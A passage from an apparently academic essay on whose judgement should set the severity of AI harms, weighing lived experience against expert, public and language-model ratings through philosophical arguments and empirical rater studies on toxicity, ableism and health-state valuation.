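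The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes the boldest general statement of this argument in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), where she writes that minoritised populations, who experience harm disproportionately, "hold the epistemic authority to recognize injustice and harm". Although this phrase suggests sole authority, she also calls these groups "better suited" to recognise harm than the people who build and deploy models, which is a comparison. She concludes that work on just technologies needs to proceed from their testimony, which leaves room for other evidence. Her claim is also about recognising harm, and a person can be the first to recognise a harm without being the only one who can say how serious it is.

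Most writers who make strong claims are defending the view that the accounts of people who experience a harm are indispensable. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) draws on Collins to argue that only questioning that starts outside the dominant technical frame can unsettle it. If the agency uses a questionnaire to ask claimants to rate three listed harms, it will probably never hear about a fourth.

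In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI*, a proposal written for the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2021) make the most detailed case for asking affected people about severity. They reason that all three components of severity can differ between groups, so a wide range of perspectives brings in "essential first-hand knowledge" of how groups experience harms differently. For example, a group with little money or standing may find it harder to recover from the same loss, so an assessor who asks only how reversible the loss is in general will misjudge its remediability for the people it hits hardest.

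In this procedure, the project team and the affected people, or proxies who speak for them, both judge whether each harm is catastrophic, critical, serious or minor, and which groups would suffer it most acutely. They then meet to compare results. The team's answers remain part of the assessment, so neither side has sole authority. The case for asking affected people is strong where groups disagree about how serious a harm is, but weaker where the answer is clear without an interview, such as whether wrongful imprisonment is worse than an annoying form.

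In *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report*, Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024) credit participants in a 2023 workshop with "intimate knowledge" of AI's impacts, gained through lived experience or advocacy work. About half of the 53 participants were members of, or advocates for, communities that AI systems severely affect. An advocate who has worked with 200 claimants may therefore have relevant knowledge without having experienced the harm themselves.

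Karine Gentelet, who gives talks on AI and human rights, tells audiences who feel unqualified that they don't need to be mechanics to know how bad being hit by a car would be. *Needed* (2024), her essay in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the comparison to argue for an active role for citizens. It works well against technical experts who want to make these judgements alone. But it also undermines the claim that only those who experience a harm can characterise it, since most people who know that being hit by a car is terrible have never been hit by one.

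Other papers treat experience as one kind of evidence among several. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (2025) proposes bringing lived experience into the design of systems for education and healthcare to inform goals and expectations. *Farsight* (2024), which presents a tool that helps people building AI applications anticipate harms, lists lived experience, background and organisational culture as influences on how severe a harm seems. On this account, experience partly explains why raters differ, and even raters who worked on responsible AI agreed little. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) goes somewhat further, arguing that people with a marginalised standpoint often have better access to knowledge about certain subjects, such as whether a flattering stereotype of Black women does harm, but that non-members can acquire the standpoint by reflecting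 and enquiring together with members of the group.

### Harms that the victim cannot report

Giving sole authority to the people who experience a harm works worst when they do not notice it. Milano and Prunkl describe a US healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, partly because it used past spending on care as a proxy for health. The Black patients knew what it was like to be ill, but they did not know that an algorithm was scoring them or that an equally ill white patient would have received a higher score.

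A defender can answer that auditors detect the harm and patients then characterise it by saying how bad it was. This works in many cases, but it fails when the person harmed did not experience the harm. Milano and Prunkl also mention research in which Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs when a user's gender was set to female. A woman who never saw the advertisement has no experience of the loss to report. If she learns of it later, she has to estimate what it cost her from salaries and hiring rates, which anybody can look up.

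Death is a simpler counterexample. Leslie and colleagues place the loss of the right to life in their highest category, and hardly anyone would disagree, although nobody who rated it had experienced death. Very young children can't describe what happened to them. Some of the children whom social workers removed from their homes in the Dutch affair were presumably too young to explain what that meant to them. People who are not yet born can't be asked about a system that will shape their lives.

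The usual answer is to let someone speak for them. Leslie and colleagues accept proxies, and so does *Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), a guide to human rights impact assessment from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. A parent or a survivors' group will often do this better than an official could. But the proxy is judging a harm that fell on somebody else. If a mother can characterise what removal did to her two-year-old, then closeness and attention can replace experience to some degree, and a foster parent or a child psychologist may have some of both. A defender who accepts proxies therefore has to ask how much a given person knows about the harm, and having lived through it is one very good way of knowing.

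Harms spread thinly over many people raise a different problem, because each victim sees only a small part. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of posts that fall just short of hate speech. One may do little, but thousands in a region with ethnic tensions can lead to violence. Leslie and colleagues warn that cumulative harms are often incremental and hard to perceive, and that judging them may take research and advice from domain experts.

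The benefits agency could cause a harm of this kind. Suppose its fraud checks frighten 2% of its 100,000 claimants into giving up benefits they are entitled to. Each of the 2,000 households knows why it stopped claiming but cannot see that 1,999 others did the same, and it is because so many stopped that this is a failure of the benefits system rather than a private decision.

Affected people can discover such a pattern by comparing notes, as Farley's students did. This is the best reply available, and it fits standpoint theory, which holds that people achieve a standpoint collectively. Milano and Prunkl doubt that it will work as well for profiling. When every user gets a different selection of posts, prices or advertisements, people have little in common to compare, a condition Milano and Prunkl call epistemic fragmentation. *Hidden risks* uses the term "hermeneutic harm" for the inability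 to make sense of a harmful event or come to terms with it, and argues that AI makes this more likely even when nobody designed or used the system badly. If people do pool what they know, they have moved from experience to counting and comparing cases, which statisticians and caseworkers with access to the files can help them do.

### When testimony misleads

People can also know what happened to them and still underrate how bad it was. Philosophers call the cause adaptive preferences, meaning that people come to want less because they can't get more. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People don't choose to adjust in this way, so they can underrate a harm even when they describe it sincerely.

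Amartya Sen used the idea against economists who measure welfare by how satisfied people say they are. He cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had known nothing else and apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to discuss it.

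A claimant who has waited for money every winter for ten years may rate a three-month delay as "low". If the agency takes that rating at face value, it will give priority to people who are used to better treatment, and its own past failures will have lowered the claimant's rating.

The best reply is that officials can misuse this reasoning. They can dismiss any inconvenient answer as adapted, and someone committing what Fricker calls testimonial injustice can believe they are only correcting for adaptation. Some adaptation is also real recovery, and a person who has learned to live well with a loss may know something about it that a horrified outsider does not. In Nussbaum's example, the women changed their own minds once they had information and company, which suggests a fairer test than an official's suspicion. The agency could tell claimants how long other people wait and then ask again.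 If the claimants still rate the harm as low, the agency has much less reason to override them.

Adaptation also mostly lowers ratings of harm. It is a reason to distrust people with few alternatives when they say "it wasn't so bad", but not when they say "it ruined us". Other pressures, such as the prospect of compensation, can inflate ratings, so reports of severe harm are also open to question.

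In *Elite Capture* (2022), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. People get into the rooms where decisions are made because they have education, contacts or time, and these advantages often set them apart from the people they are supposed to represent. Deference then directs attention to the best-placed members of the group and relieves everyone else of the duty to find the others. He also denies that suffering reliably makes people wise about what they have suffered.

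People who work with lived experience make similar complaints. NSUN's *Can There Be a Lived Experience “Community”*, on mental health services, argues that institutions hear those with the time, resources and security to disclose their struggles, while those most affected by psychiatric violence are too busy surviving. Filter's *What Does “Lived Experience” Really Mean?*, on drug policy, questions how well somebody who has stopped using drugs can inform services for people who still use them. Some former users believe that quitting is the only way to get help, and would design services accordingly. Participants in the workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues organised raised concerns about the tokenisation of community representatives, and the report cautions researchers that people within any group differ.

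A defender can fairly reply that this is an objection to lazy selection, not to the authority of experience, and that the agency should ask more claimants, including those who never come to meetings. But a wider sample will produce disagreement. If 40 claimants who lived through the same delay rate it at four different levels, each may have authority over what it did to their own life, but not over what it does to claimants in general. Someone has to decide how to combine the answers, because the claimants' experience does not determine this.

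### From characterising to ranking

Even if all these objections failed and everyone who had lived through a harm could characterise it perfectly, the agency still could not rank its three harms. One claimant has faced a wrongful demand, another has waited for money, and a third has been labelled a fraud. Each says that it was very bad. Ranking the harms requires comparing them, and on the sole-authority view only someone who has lived through two harms could compare those two.

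John Stuart Mill proposed a similar rule for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861), that the better of two is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Applied to harms, the rule becomes very demanding as the list grows, because each pair needs judges who have experienced both harms. A list of *n* harms has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 harms make 3 pairs, and the 24 risks in the Delphi study make 276. Someone who had experienced 4 of the 24 could judge only 6 of those pairs.

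Different people would have to compare different pairs of harms, and their answers may not fit together. Those who have experienced the demand and the delay might find the demand worse, those who have experienced the delay and the label might find the delay worse, and those who have experienced the label and the demand might find the label worse. All could be right about their own lives, but their combined ranking would be circular, with no harm ranked as the most serious.

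People who have experienced two harms have often experienced them together. Some Dutch parents, for example, were under suspicion and in debt at the same time. They can describe what the combination was like, but may not be able to say how bad the suspicion would have been without the debt.

One way to defend the argument is to have each person rate only their own harm on a common scale. But whoever defines the points on the scale has to compare one kind of harm with another. Two people may also use "very high" for quite different degrees of suffering.

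The second option is to bring the three claimants together, let them describe what happened and ask them to agree on an order. This seems much more promising, but it only works if someone who has waited for money can learn enough from another claimant's account to judge a harm they have never suffered. If they can, then in principle so can a caseworker who listens properly. If they can't, nobody can rank the harms. Either way, giving claimants sole authority to characterise their own harms doesn't help set priorities.

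This gives fairly strong support to the claim that first-hand accounts are indispensable. Someone comparing harms needs accounts of each one from people who have experienced it, and relies on those accounts more when the harms are unlike anything in their own life. Fellow claimants may still be better listeners, because they know the agency and have less reason to excuse it.

### The Danish Institute's position

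Kernell and Veiberg come close to this view. They tell assessors to consider impacts from the perspectives of those who experience or may experience them, and require them to establish severity in dialogue with these people, organisations that represent them, or proxies. Assessors should take individual and group perceptions into account, but these "should not be considered determinative". The standard is international human rights law, and what people perceive may not match what counts as an abuse under it.

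They illustrate the point with one mistake in each direction. In the first, people claim that a social media platform is restricting their freedom of expression by "demoting" their posts, or showing them to fewer users. The evidence suggests that the platform did not demote the posts and that they just attracted little interest. In the second, a user feels safe because a platform states that it anonymises all its data. The anonymisation is flawed, so third parties might identify the user and get sensitive information. This threatens the user's right to privacy, probably without the user knowing.

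Both examples are convincing, but they are about whether a harm occurred and what caused it. Neither involves a person who is right about what happened but wrong about how bad it was. They justify checking factual claims against other evidence, but they give an assessor little reason to lower the severity rating when someone's privacy really was violated and they say it was devastating.

In the guide, Kernell and Veiberg call for severity to be assessed through professional judgement, human rights expertise and dialogue. They suggest grading scope, gravity and irremediability from A, the worst, to C. Affected people's opinions can influence the grades for gravity and irremediability. Damage to something a group values highly can be graded B for gravity, though subject experts can also identify what is highly valued. Low acceptance of a remedy by the affected group is one reason to grade irremediability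 A. Scope depends on figures. An impact on 0.1% of a platform's users matters more if those users make up 25% of a religious minority, but no member of that minority could know this percentage from experience alone.

One could object to this reliance on law on Fricker's grounds. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, an assessor who compared Carmita Wood's account with the recognised categories of abuse would have found no match. A complaint that fits no known right may be mistaken, or it may be the first report of a harm not yet recognised in law. Kernell and Veiberg ask assessors to consider all input, which allows for such harms, but their examples don't show how to distinguish them from mistaken complaints.

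In the demotion example, the platform that users accuse would also normally hold the records that could prove them wrong. The Dutch compensation scheme resolves conflicts between records and memories in the parent's favour, but pays for distress at a flat rate. Parents therefore have the last word on what happened, where records could sometimes correct them, but no say in the standard payment for the gravity of the harm, which they know best. An assessor who followed the reasoning behind the Danish examples would do nearly the opposite. They would also ask somebody independent of the platform to examine its records before telling users that they had imagined the harm.

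## How ratings differ between experts, the public, affected people and language models

Who judges a harm matters in practice only if different groups, such as claimants and caseworkers, would rate it differently. Several research teams have tested this by giving the same items to different groups of raters. Most of the items were short descriptions of what AI might do, or comments, chatbot conversations and images that some people would find harmful. None of the studies covered late benefit payments or wrongful repayment demands, so they are better evidence about raters in general than about the benefits agency's three harms.

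Groups can differ in the level of their ratings (how high they are on average) or in their order (which items are rated worst). Order matters more for setting priorities. If claimants rated every harm one point higher than caseworkers did, an agency would still fund the same reform, because the order would be the same. Level matters when a fixed threshold triggers action, for example if a platform removes every comment that scores above 7 out of 10.

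### AI experts and the public

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared how 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, ranging from loss of privacy to terrorist AI weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The experts had all published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 such researchers emailed took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

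Voters gave higher ratings on both questions, and the estimated gap was larger for impact (0.649) than for likelihood (0.306). Impact is close to severity, so voters thought bad outcomes were more probable and also that they would be worse.

Experts and voters ranked the scenarios in a much more similar order. Both groups considered existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more damaging if they happened. The main exception was misuse, such as terrorist AI weapons, which voters rated as more damaging, relative to the other scenarios, than experts did. A regulator who ranked harms by impact might therefore rank misuse higher after asking voters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

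A German survey found much the same. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to +100, the mean risk rating was 19.3 among experts and 34.7 among the public.

That question included no instruction to leave likelihood aside, so the answers may mix it with severity. Another question comes closer to measuring severity alone, because people had to assume that the development came true and then say how positive or negative it would be. The groups again differed in level, with a mean of −4.0 for the experts and −19.7 for the public. They largely agreed on the order of the 71 items, and their answers had a correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean that they rose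 and fell together perfectly.

Average ratings obscure large differences between experts and the public on some topics, in both directions. The public rated self-driving cars as risky (36.1), while experts did not (−11.1). But experts gave higher risk ratings than the public to an AI that "knows everything about me" (74.4 against 60.8) and to one that divides society (58.3 against 46.7). Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much a person's overall verdict on AI depended on the risks and benefits they saw. The weight of risk was −0.361 for the public and −0.195 for experts, so an expert and a member of the public who agreed about the size of a risk could still disagree about how bad the development was.

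Some of the ratings are hard to take literally. The public gave the destruction of humanity a mean rating of −43.4, while the experts gave it −80.8. The public rated an AI that supervises people's private lives more negatively, at −50.6, though few people can think that surveillance is worse than extinction. Different people rated the two items, and the public's answers clustered more narrowly than the experts', so the odd results may partly reflect how people used the scale. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that short scenarios capture quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

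It is also unclear how much of the gap expertise explains, because the two groups differed in sex and age. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. These surveys recruited AI researchers, who worried less than the public, while the Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts do. An agency could therefore get ratings above or below the public's, depending on which experts it consults.

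### People who have been targets

These surveys can't show how experience affects ratings, because most of the developments they covered had not happened to anybody. Studies of abusive content can show this, since many internet users have been abused online.

The largest of these studies is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). In it, 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated every comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five agreed on only 15% of the comments. The researchers had deliberately included more comments that people were likely to disagree about.

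Participants who said they had been targets of toxic content were more likely to rate a comment as at least moderately toxic. Their odds of doing so were 1.483 times those of other participants, after adjustment for age, politics, religion and other characteristics. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a person who had never been a target rated 20% of comments as toxic, the figure for an otherwise similar target would be about 27%:

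0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

0.25 × 1.483 ≈ 0.371

0.371 / 1.371 ≈ 27%

Having witnessed toxic content multiplied the odds by 0.780, which would lower the same 20% to about 16%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets may empathise with others who could be hurt, and that witnesses may have become desensitised or may compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. The researchers did not test these explanations. They also asked participants about their experiences after the rating task, so people who had just called several comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target.

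Other characteristics had effects of a similar size or larger. The odds were 1.644 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.330 times as high for parents as for non-parents, and 1.840 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. The 1.483 for targets is therefore not enough to show that they recognise toxicity better, because the same reasoning would apply to religious people. There may be a good reason to treat targets differently, for instance that they know what such comments lead to, but it would have to come from evidence other than the ratings.

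Kumar and colleagues also tried to make an automated filter match people's ratings more closely. On average, its accuracy improved by 22% when they chose a separate threshold for each demographic group and by 86% when they chose one for each person, so people within a group evidently differed a great deal.

### When group identity matters

Race, gender and age are the usual stand-ins for experience because recruiters can easily ask about them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examined how well these traits predict ratings in DICES, a dataset of 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The 252 raters lived in the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them judged each conversation.

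In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user got back. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) judged this unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reference. The groups are small, and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it does not show how often such gaps occur.

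Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone clearly predicted the ratings, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to answer something other than "safe", and East Asian women were less likely than White men to answer "unsafe". Including these combinations improved the statistical model only a little, raising the share of variation explained by the raters' characteristics and the round of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%. These results differ from those for the lynching conversation, probably because a group's history affects its ratings mainly when an item touches on that history, and most of the 1,340 conversations did not.

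*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a later study of images, supports this reading. Its dataset, DIVE, was built from 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of roughly equal size, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. For each image they rated, they said how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

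Average differences between groups were small. The probability that a Black rater rated harm to themselves higher than a White rater did was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Between women and men it was 0.55. The gaps were larger for some images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from all other raters. Among 450 images chosen as examples of bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the comparison panels passed as safe. A company that never asked these groups would probably miss most of those images.

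Groups' ratings were closer when raters estimated how other people would react. In pairs of one Black and one White rater, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher rating fell from 0.57 to 0.53. For pairs of women and men, the corresponding probability fell from 0.55 to 0.52. This could mean that people know quite a lot about harms they do not feel themselves, which would weaken the case for asking only those who do. But the question did not specify who the "others" were, so White and Black raters may have imagined the same average viewer. Agreement about that viewer does not show that either group could predict the other's ratings.

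Specialists missed some of the harms too. Five raters trained in safety policy had previously judged each image, and their majority verdict often passed biased images that the diverse panel considered harmful. They missed fewer violent or sexually explicit images. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so the study can't separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds, or show that experience teaches people things about bias that training does not.

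### Disabled people, classifiers and language models

Platforms receive too many posts for people to read them all, so software does much of the rating. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) tested how well the software's ratings match the judgement of the people a comment targets. They collected 175 ableist comments (comments that express prejudice against disabled people) and 25 others for comparison. They recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States, who each rated up to 10 comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. Three toxicity classifiers (programs built to detect abusive text) and four language models rated all 200.

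| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Toxicity of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 |
| Three classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | not rated | 1.34 to 2.21 |

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled people did, and the two groups hardly differed on the other comments. The classifiers rated the ableist comments far lower than either group did. The paper's text gives the classifiers' average for these comments as 2.46, which doesn't match its table, but the gap is large either way. The language models came much closer to the human ratings. They rated toxicity lower than disabled people did mainly for comments with no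 openly hostile words. For example, disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67, and GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

Some of the gap may come from the study's design. The researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained about them, so at least one disabled person already considered each of those comments offensive. The human raters read definitions of toxicity and ableism, but the models did not. The classifiers' scores also mean something different from a person's rating. According to Kumar and colleagues, Google's Perspective, the best-known classifier, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. A low score can therefore mean that few people would object to a comment, even if it would devastate the person it targets.

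The models' toxicity ratings also show why level and order need separate checks. Gemini's ratings were the furthest below those of disabled people, but their order was the closest to disabled people's, with a rank correlation of 0.509. GPT-4's ratings were nearer in level but had the weakest rank correlation, 0.362. Gemini would therefore have been better for deciding which comments to deal with first, and GPT-4 for applying a fixed threshold.

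A model's average rating can also be close to people's in one version but not in the next. In a follow-up study, *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) gave 100 of the comments to newer versions of most of these models. Gemini's mean ableism rating for ableist comments was now 9.32, far above the 6.47 from disabled people in the United States. The comments and scale differed slightly between the studies, but these differences could hardly explain why Gemini went from rating ableism too low to rating it too high. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so an organisation that relies on one would need to repeat the comparison with every new version.

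The follow-up also included 45 disabled people in India, four Indian language models and Hindi translations of the comments. Indian raters gave the ableist comments a mean toxicity of 7.13, compared with 6.55 in the United States. The two groups also ranked the comments differently, with a correlation of about 0.5. US raters gave "It's amazing how positive you are!" an ableism rating of 5.28 because they found such praise condescending. Indian raters gave it 1.63, and many described such remarks as encouraging. Indian raters gave "Are you sure your partner loves you?" 8.13 for ableism, while US raters gave it 0.67. The US raters thought it was rude but could be said to anyone, while the Indian raters wrote about the fear of being a burden.

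The two groups of disabled people differed by 3.65 points in their ratings of the comment about being positive, more than three times the average gap between disabled and non-disabled people in the earlier study. Both groups were disabled and had lived experience, so neither fact can explain the difference. An assessor who asks disabled people about a harm may find that they disagree with one another more than with non-disabled people.

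US-built models rated ableism higher than the Indian participants did, and the Indian-built models mostly rated it lower. The US-built models gave lower ratings when the comments were in Hindi, although Indian raters judged comments in the two languages alike. The US-built models gave "What is wrong with you?" a mean toxicity of 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi.

One possible remedy is to tell a model whose point of view to take. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma. When the prompt described the rater's gender, age and ethnicity, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.024 to about 0.23, which is still weak. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, gave three models 43,050 prompts together with demographic details, and found that these details barely changed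 the safety scores. They regard this stability as a strength. It could equally be a weakness, because people from different groups rate some items differently, and a model that always gives the same score can't reproduce those differences. The study collected no new human ratings to show which scores were closer to people's own.

The results seem less favourable to language models than the incident tracker's pilot test, in which several models gave ratings close to those of two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research. But a model's ratings can closely match those of such reviewers and still differ greatly from those of the people affected by a harm, so a claim that a model "agrees with humans" means little unless it specifies which humans.

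### Recruiting for experience or asking about it

In most of these studies, raters fill in a form about who they are, and the researchers assume that raters draw on their experience when they judge an item. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption in *Activating the Annotator* with 104 people in the United States and Canada. They used 30 ambiguous social media posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. The posts contained no slurs or threats, and the researchers designed them so that people with relevant experience might read them differently. Each person rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

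Half of the experiment's 104 participants had relevant experience according to a recruitment filter (for posts about immigration, they had migrated themselves). Separately, 60 of the 104 went through a procedure called AXLE before rating any posts. They read a short story about a local conflict, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and a chatbot asked them up to five questions about how the story related to their own lives. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating the posts. The other 44 went straight to the rating.

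Harm ratings did not differ detectably between participants recruited for their experience and other participants (*p* = .61). Those recruited for their experience did say the posts felt more relevant to their own lives (3.38 against 2.97 on a five-point scale).

Prompting people to recall their experience raised their harm ratings. The mean was 3.12 among those who had gone through AXLE and 2.78 among the others (*p* = .029), and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% compared with 9.5%. The effect was somewhat larger among people the filter had classed as lacking relevant experience. Many of them drew on something the filter did not cover, such as their social class or the region where they grew up.

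Agreement fell at the same time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.111 without the procedure and 0.066 with it. Both values are very low, partly because the researchers chose posts that would divide people.

Lived experience may still matter despite the first result, because with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The filter for relevant experience was also crude. Every woman counted as having it for posts about gender and sexuality, and seven people in the group without it later said they had direct experience of their topic.

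The second result has another possible explanation, which Munir and colleagues discuss. Participants in experiments often try to give the answers they think the researchers want. Those who had just told a chatbot about their own history knew that the study was about lived experience, and they may have guessed that the researchers wanted higher harm ratings. The comparison group had no such hint. Munir and colleagues reply that if these participants had all been trying to please the researchers, they would have agreed with one another more, but they agreed less.

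This answer is only partly convincing, because agreement can also fall when some people pick up on an expectation and others ignore it. The results by topic are more informative, though each rests on ten posts or fewer. For posts about religion, the mean rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread of ratings stayed about the same, as would happen if people shared a wish to please. For posts about gender, the mean hardly moved (2.94 and 2.88), but the spread grew because people moved in opposite directions. A wish to please doesn't explain that, so the procedure probably brought out some real differences. A stronger test would give the comparison group an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

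Whichever explanation is right, an agency could get different ratings from the same people by changing how it asks. It would probably get higher severity ratings if it first interviewed claimants about their worst month than if it sent them a form. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use such a procedure to get the ratings they wanted.

### Why patients often rate their condition as less bad

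So far, the people closest to a harm have mostly rated it as worse than others did. Health economists have long known that the reverse can happen, with patients often rating their own condition as less bad than the public imagines. Health economists use such ratings to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure the benefit of a treatment by multiplying the years a person lives by a value for their state of health. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and researchers find the values in between by asking people how bad each state is.

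The choice of rater can change which treatments a health service pays for. Suppose the public gives a chronic condition a value of 0.5 and patients give it 0.7 (both figures are invented). A cure that restores somebody to full health for ten years would bring:

10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs with the public's value

10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs with the patients' value

Because patients rate their condition as less severe than the public does, using their rating makes a cure look less worthwhile. But it makes a treatment that extends their lives by ten years without improving the condition look more worthwhile, since that treatment would be worth 7 QALYs with the patients' value and 5 with the public's. Asking affected people therefore does not always favour them.

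The best-known example is the "disability paradox", a term from the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the seemingly surprising finding that people with severe impairments tend to report a high quality of life. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and more than half rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Those who answered positively often mentioned new ways of coping and abilities they still had, while those who answered negatively often mentioned pain and fatigue.

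*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, an article about people who are aware after a brain injury but appear unresponsive, discusses several explanations for why disabled people rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect. Disabled people may use the scale differently, so that "very good" means very good for someone in their position. Research suggests that this happens but that it doesn't explain most of the gap. When healthy people imagine a disability, they concentrate on what would change and forget how much of life would stay the same, an error known as the focusing illusion. They also underestimate how far people adapt.

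If these mistakes are the main cause, the patients' ratings are the better guide to what the condition is like. If the patients have adaptive preferences, their ratings may understate the harm. A survey that records only the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Patients and the public may be answering different questions. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive paralysing disease ALS, rejects Albrecht and Devlieger's idea that people weigh the good in their lives against the bad. When asked about their quality of life, participants reported the good things they still experienced and took their impairments as given. A healthy person who imagines having ALS is more likely to think about what they would lose. Their ratings will therefore differ even if both answer sincerely and accurately.

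A good life with a condition also doesn't prove that the condition did no harm. *Disability, discrimination and death*, a paper on the treatment of newborn infants, distinguishes between whether life in a wheelchair is worth living and whether being able to walk is generally better. Someone can answer yes to both. Not everyone adapts, either. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites research in which some people's well-being declined for a long time after they became disabled. It also cites a writer named Koch, who doubts that there is a paradox, since money, social support and ways of coping could explain why many disabled people live well.

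### Whose values should count

The British and Dutch agencies that assess new medical treatments use the public's values, while the Swedish agency for dental and pharmaceutical benefits prefers those of patients. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, a study of people with chronic back pain, gives the main argument for each choice. The public pays for health care in most countries, so its preferences should guide the spending. But health care exists to improve patients' health, and patients understand their own health better than people who can only imagine it.

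One of these arguments is about who has the right to decide how to spend shared money, and the other is about who knows what a condition is like. A taxpayer could have the right to decide and still guess wrongly about an illness, so better evidence about patients' lives would not refute the taxpayer's claim to that right. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, found 82 articles that argued for one side or the other and sorted their arguments into 16 themes for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. The disagreement has persisted across all these articles, which suggests that it is not only about facts.

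In *Interpretations of Utility and Their Implications for the Valuation of Health* (2008), the economist Paul Dolan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that preferences about imagined health states are a poor guide to how people in those states feel over time. In *Patient and General Public Preferences for Health States* (2016), Matthijs Versteegh and Werner Brouwer proposed that official guidelines should require results based on both patients' and the general public's values, so that decision-makers can see whether the choice makes a difference.

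*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that the dispute combines two choices: whose values to use, and whether people should rate their own state or an imagined one. Patients can rate conditions they have never had, and members of the public can rate their own current health. The same distinction applies to AI harms. A claimant who has waited three months for money can rate that delay from experience, but has to imagine a fraud label they have never had, much as a caseworker would.

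It may also help explain why targets of abuse tend to give higher ratings than others, while patients give lower ones. Patients are rating a life they have had time to get used to, whereas targets are rating a new comment that reminds them of an attack. Claimants at the agency might likewise rate a delay that recurs every winter as milder than caseworkers expect, and an accusation of fraud as worse. This is a guess that none of these studies tested, but it is a reason not to assume that affected people will always give higher ratings.

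### Why a difference does not show who is right

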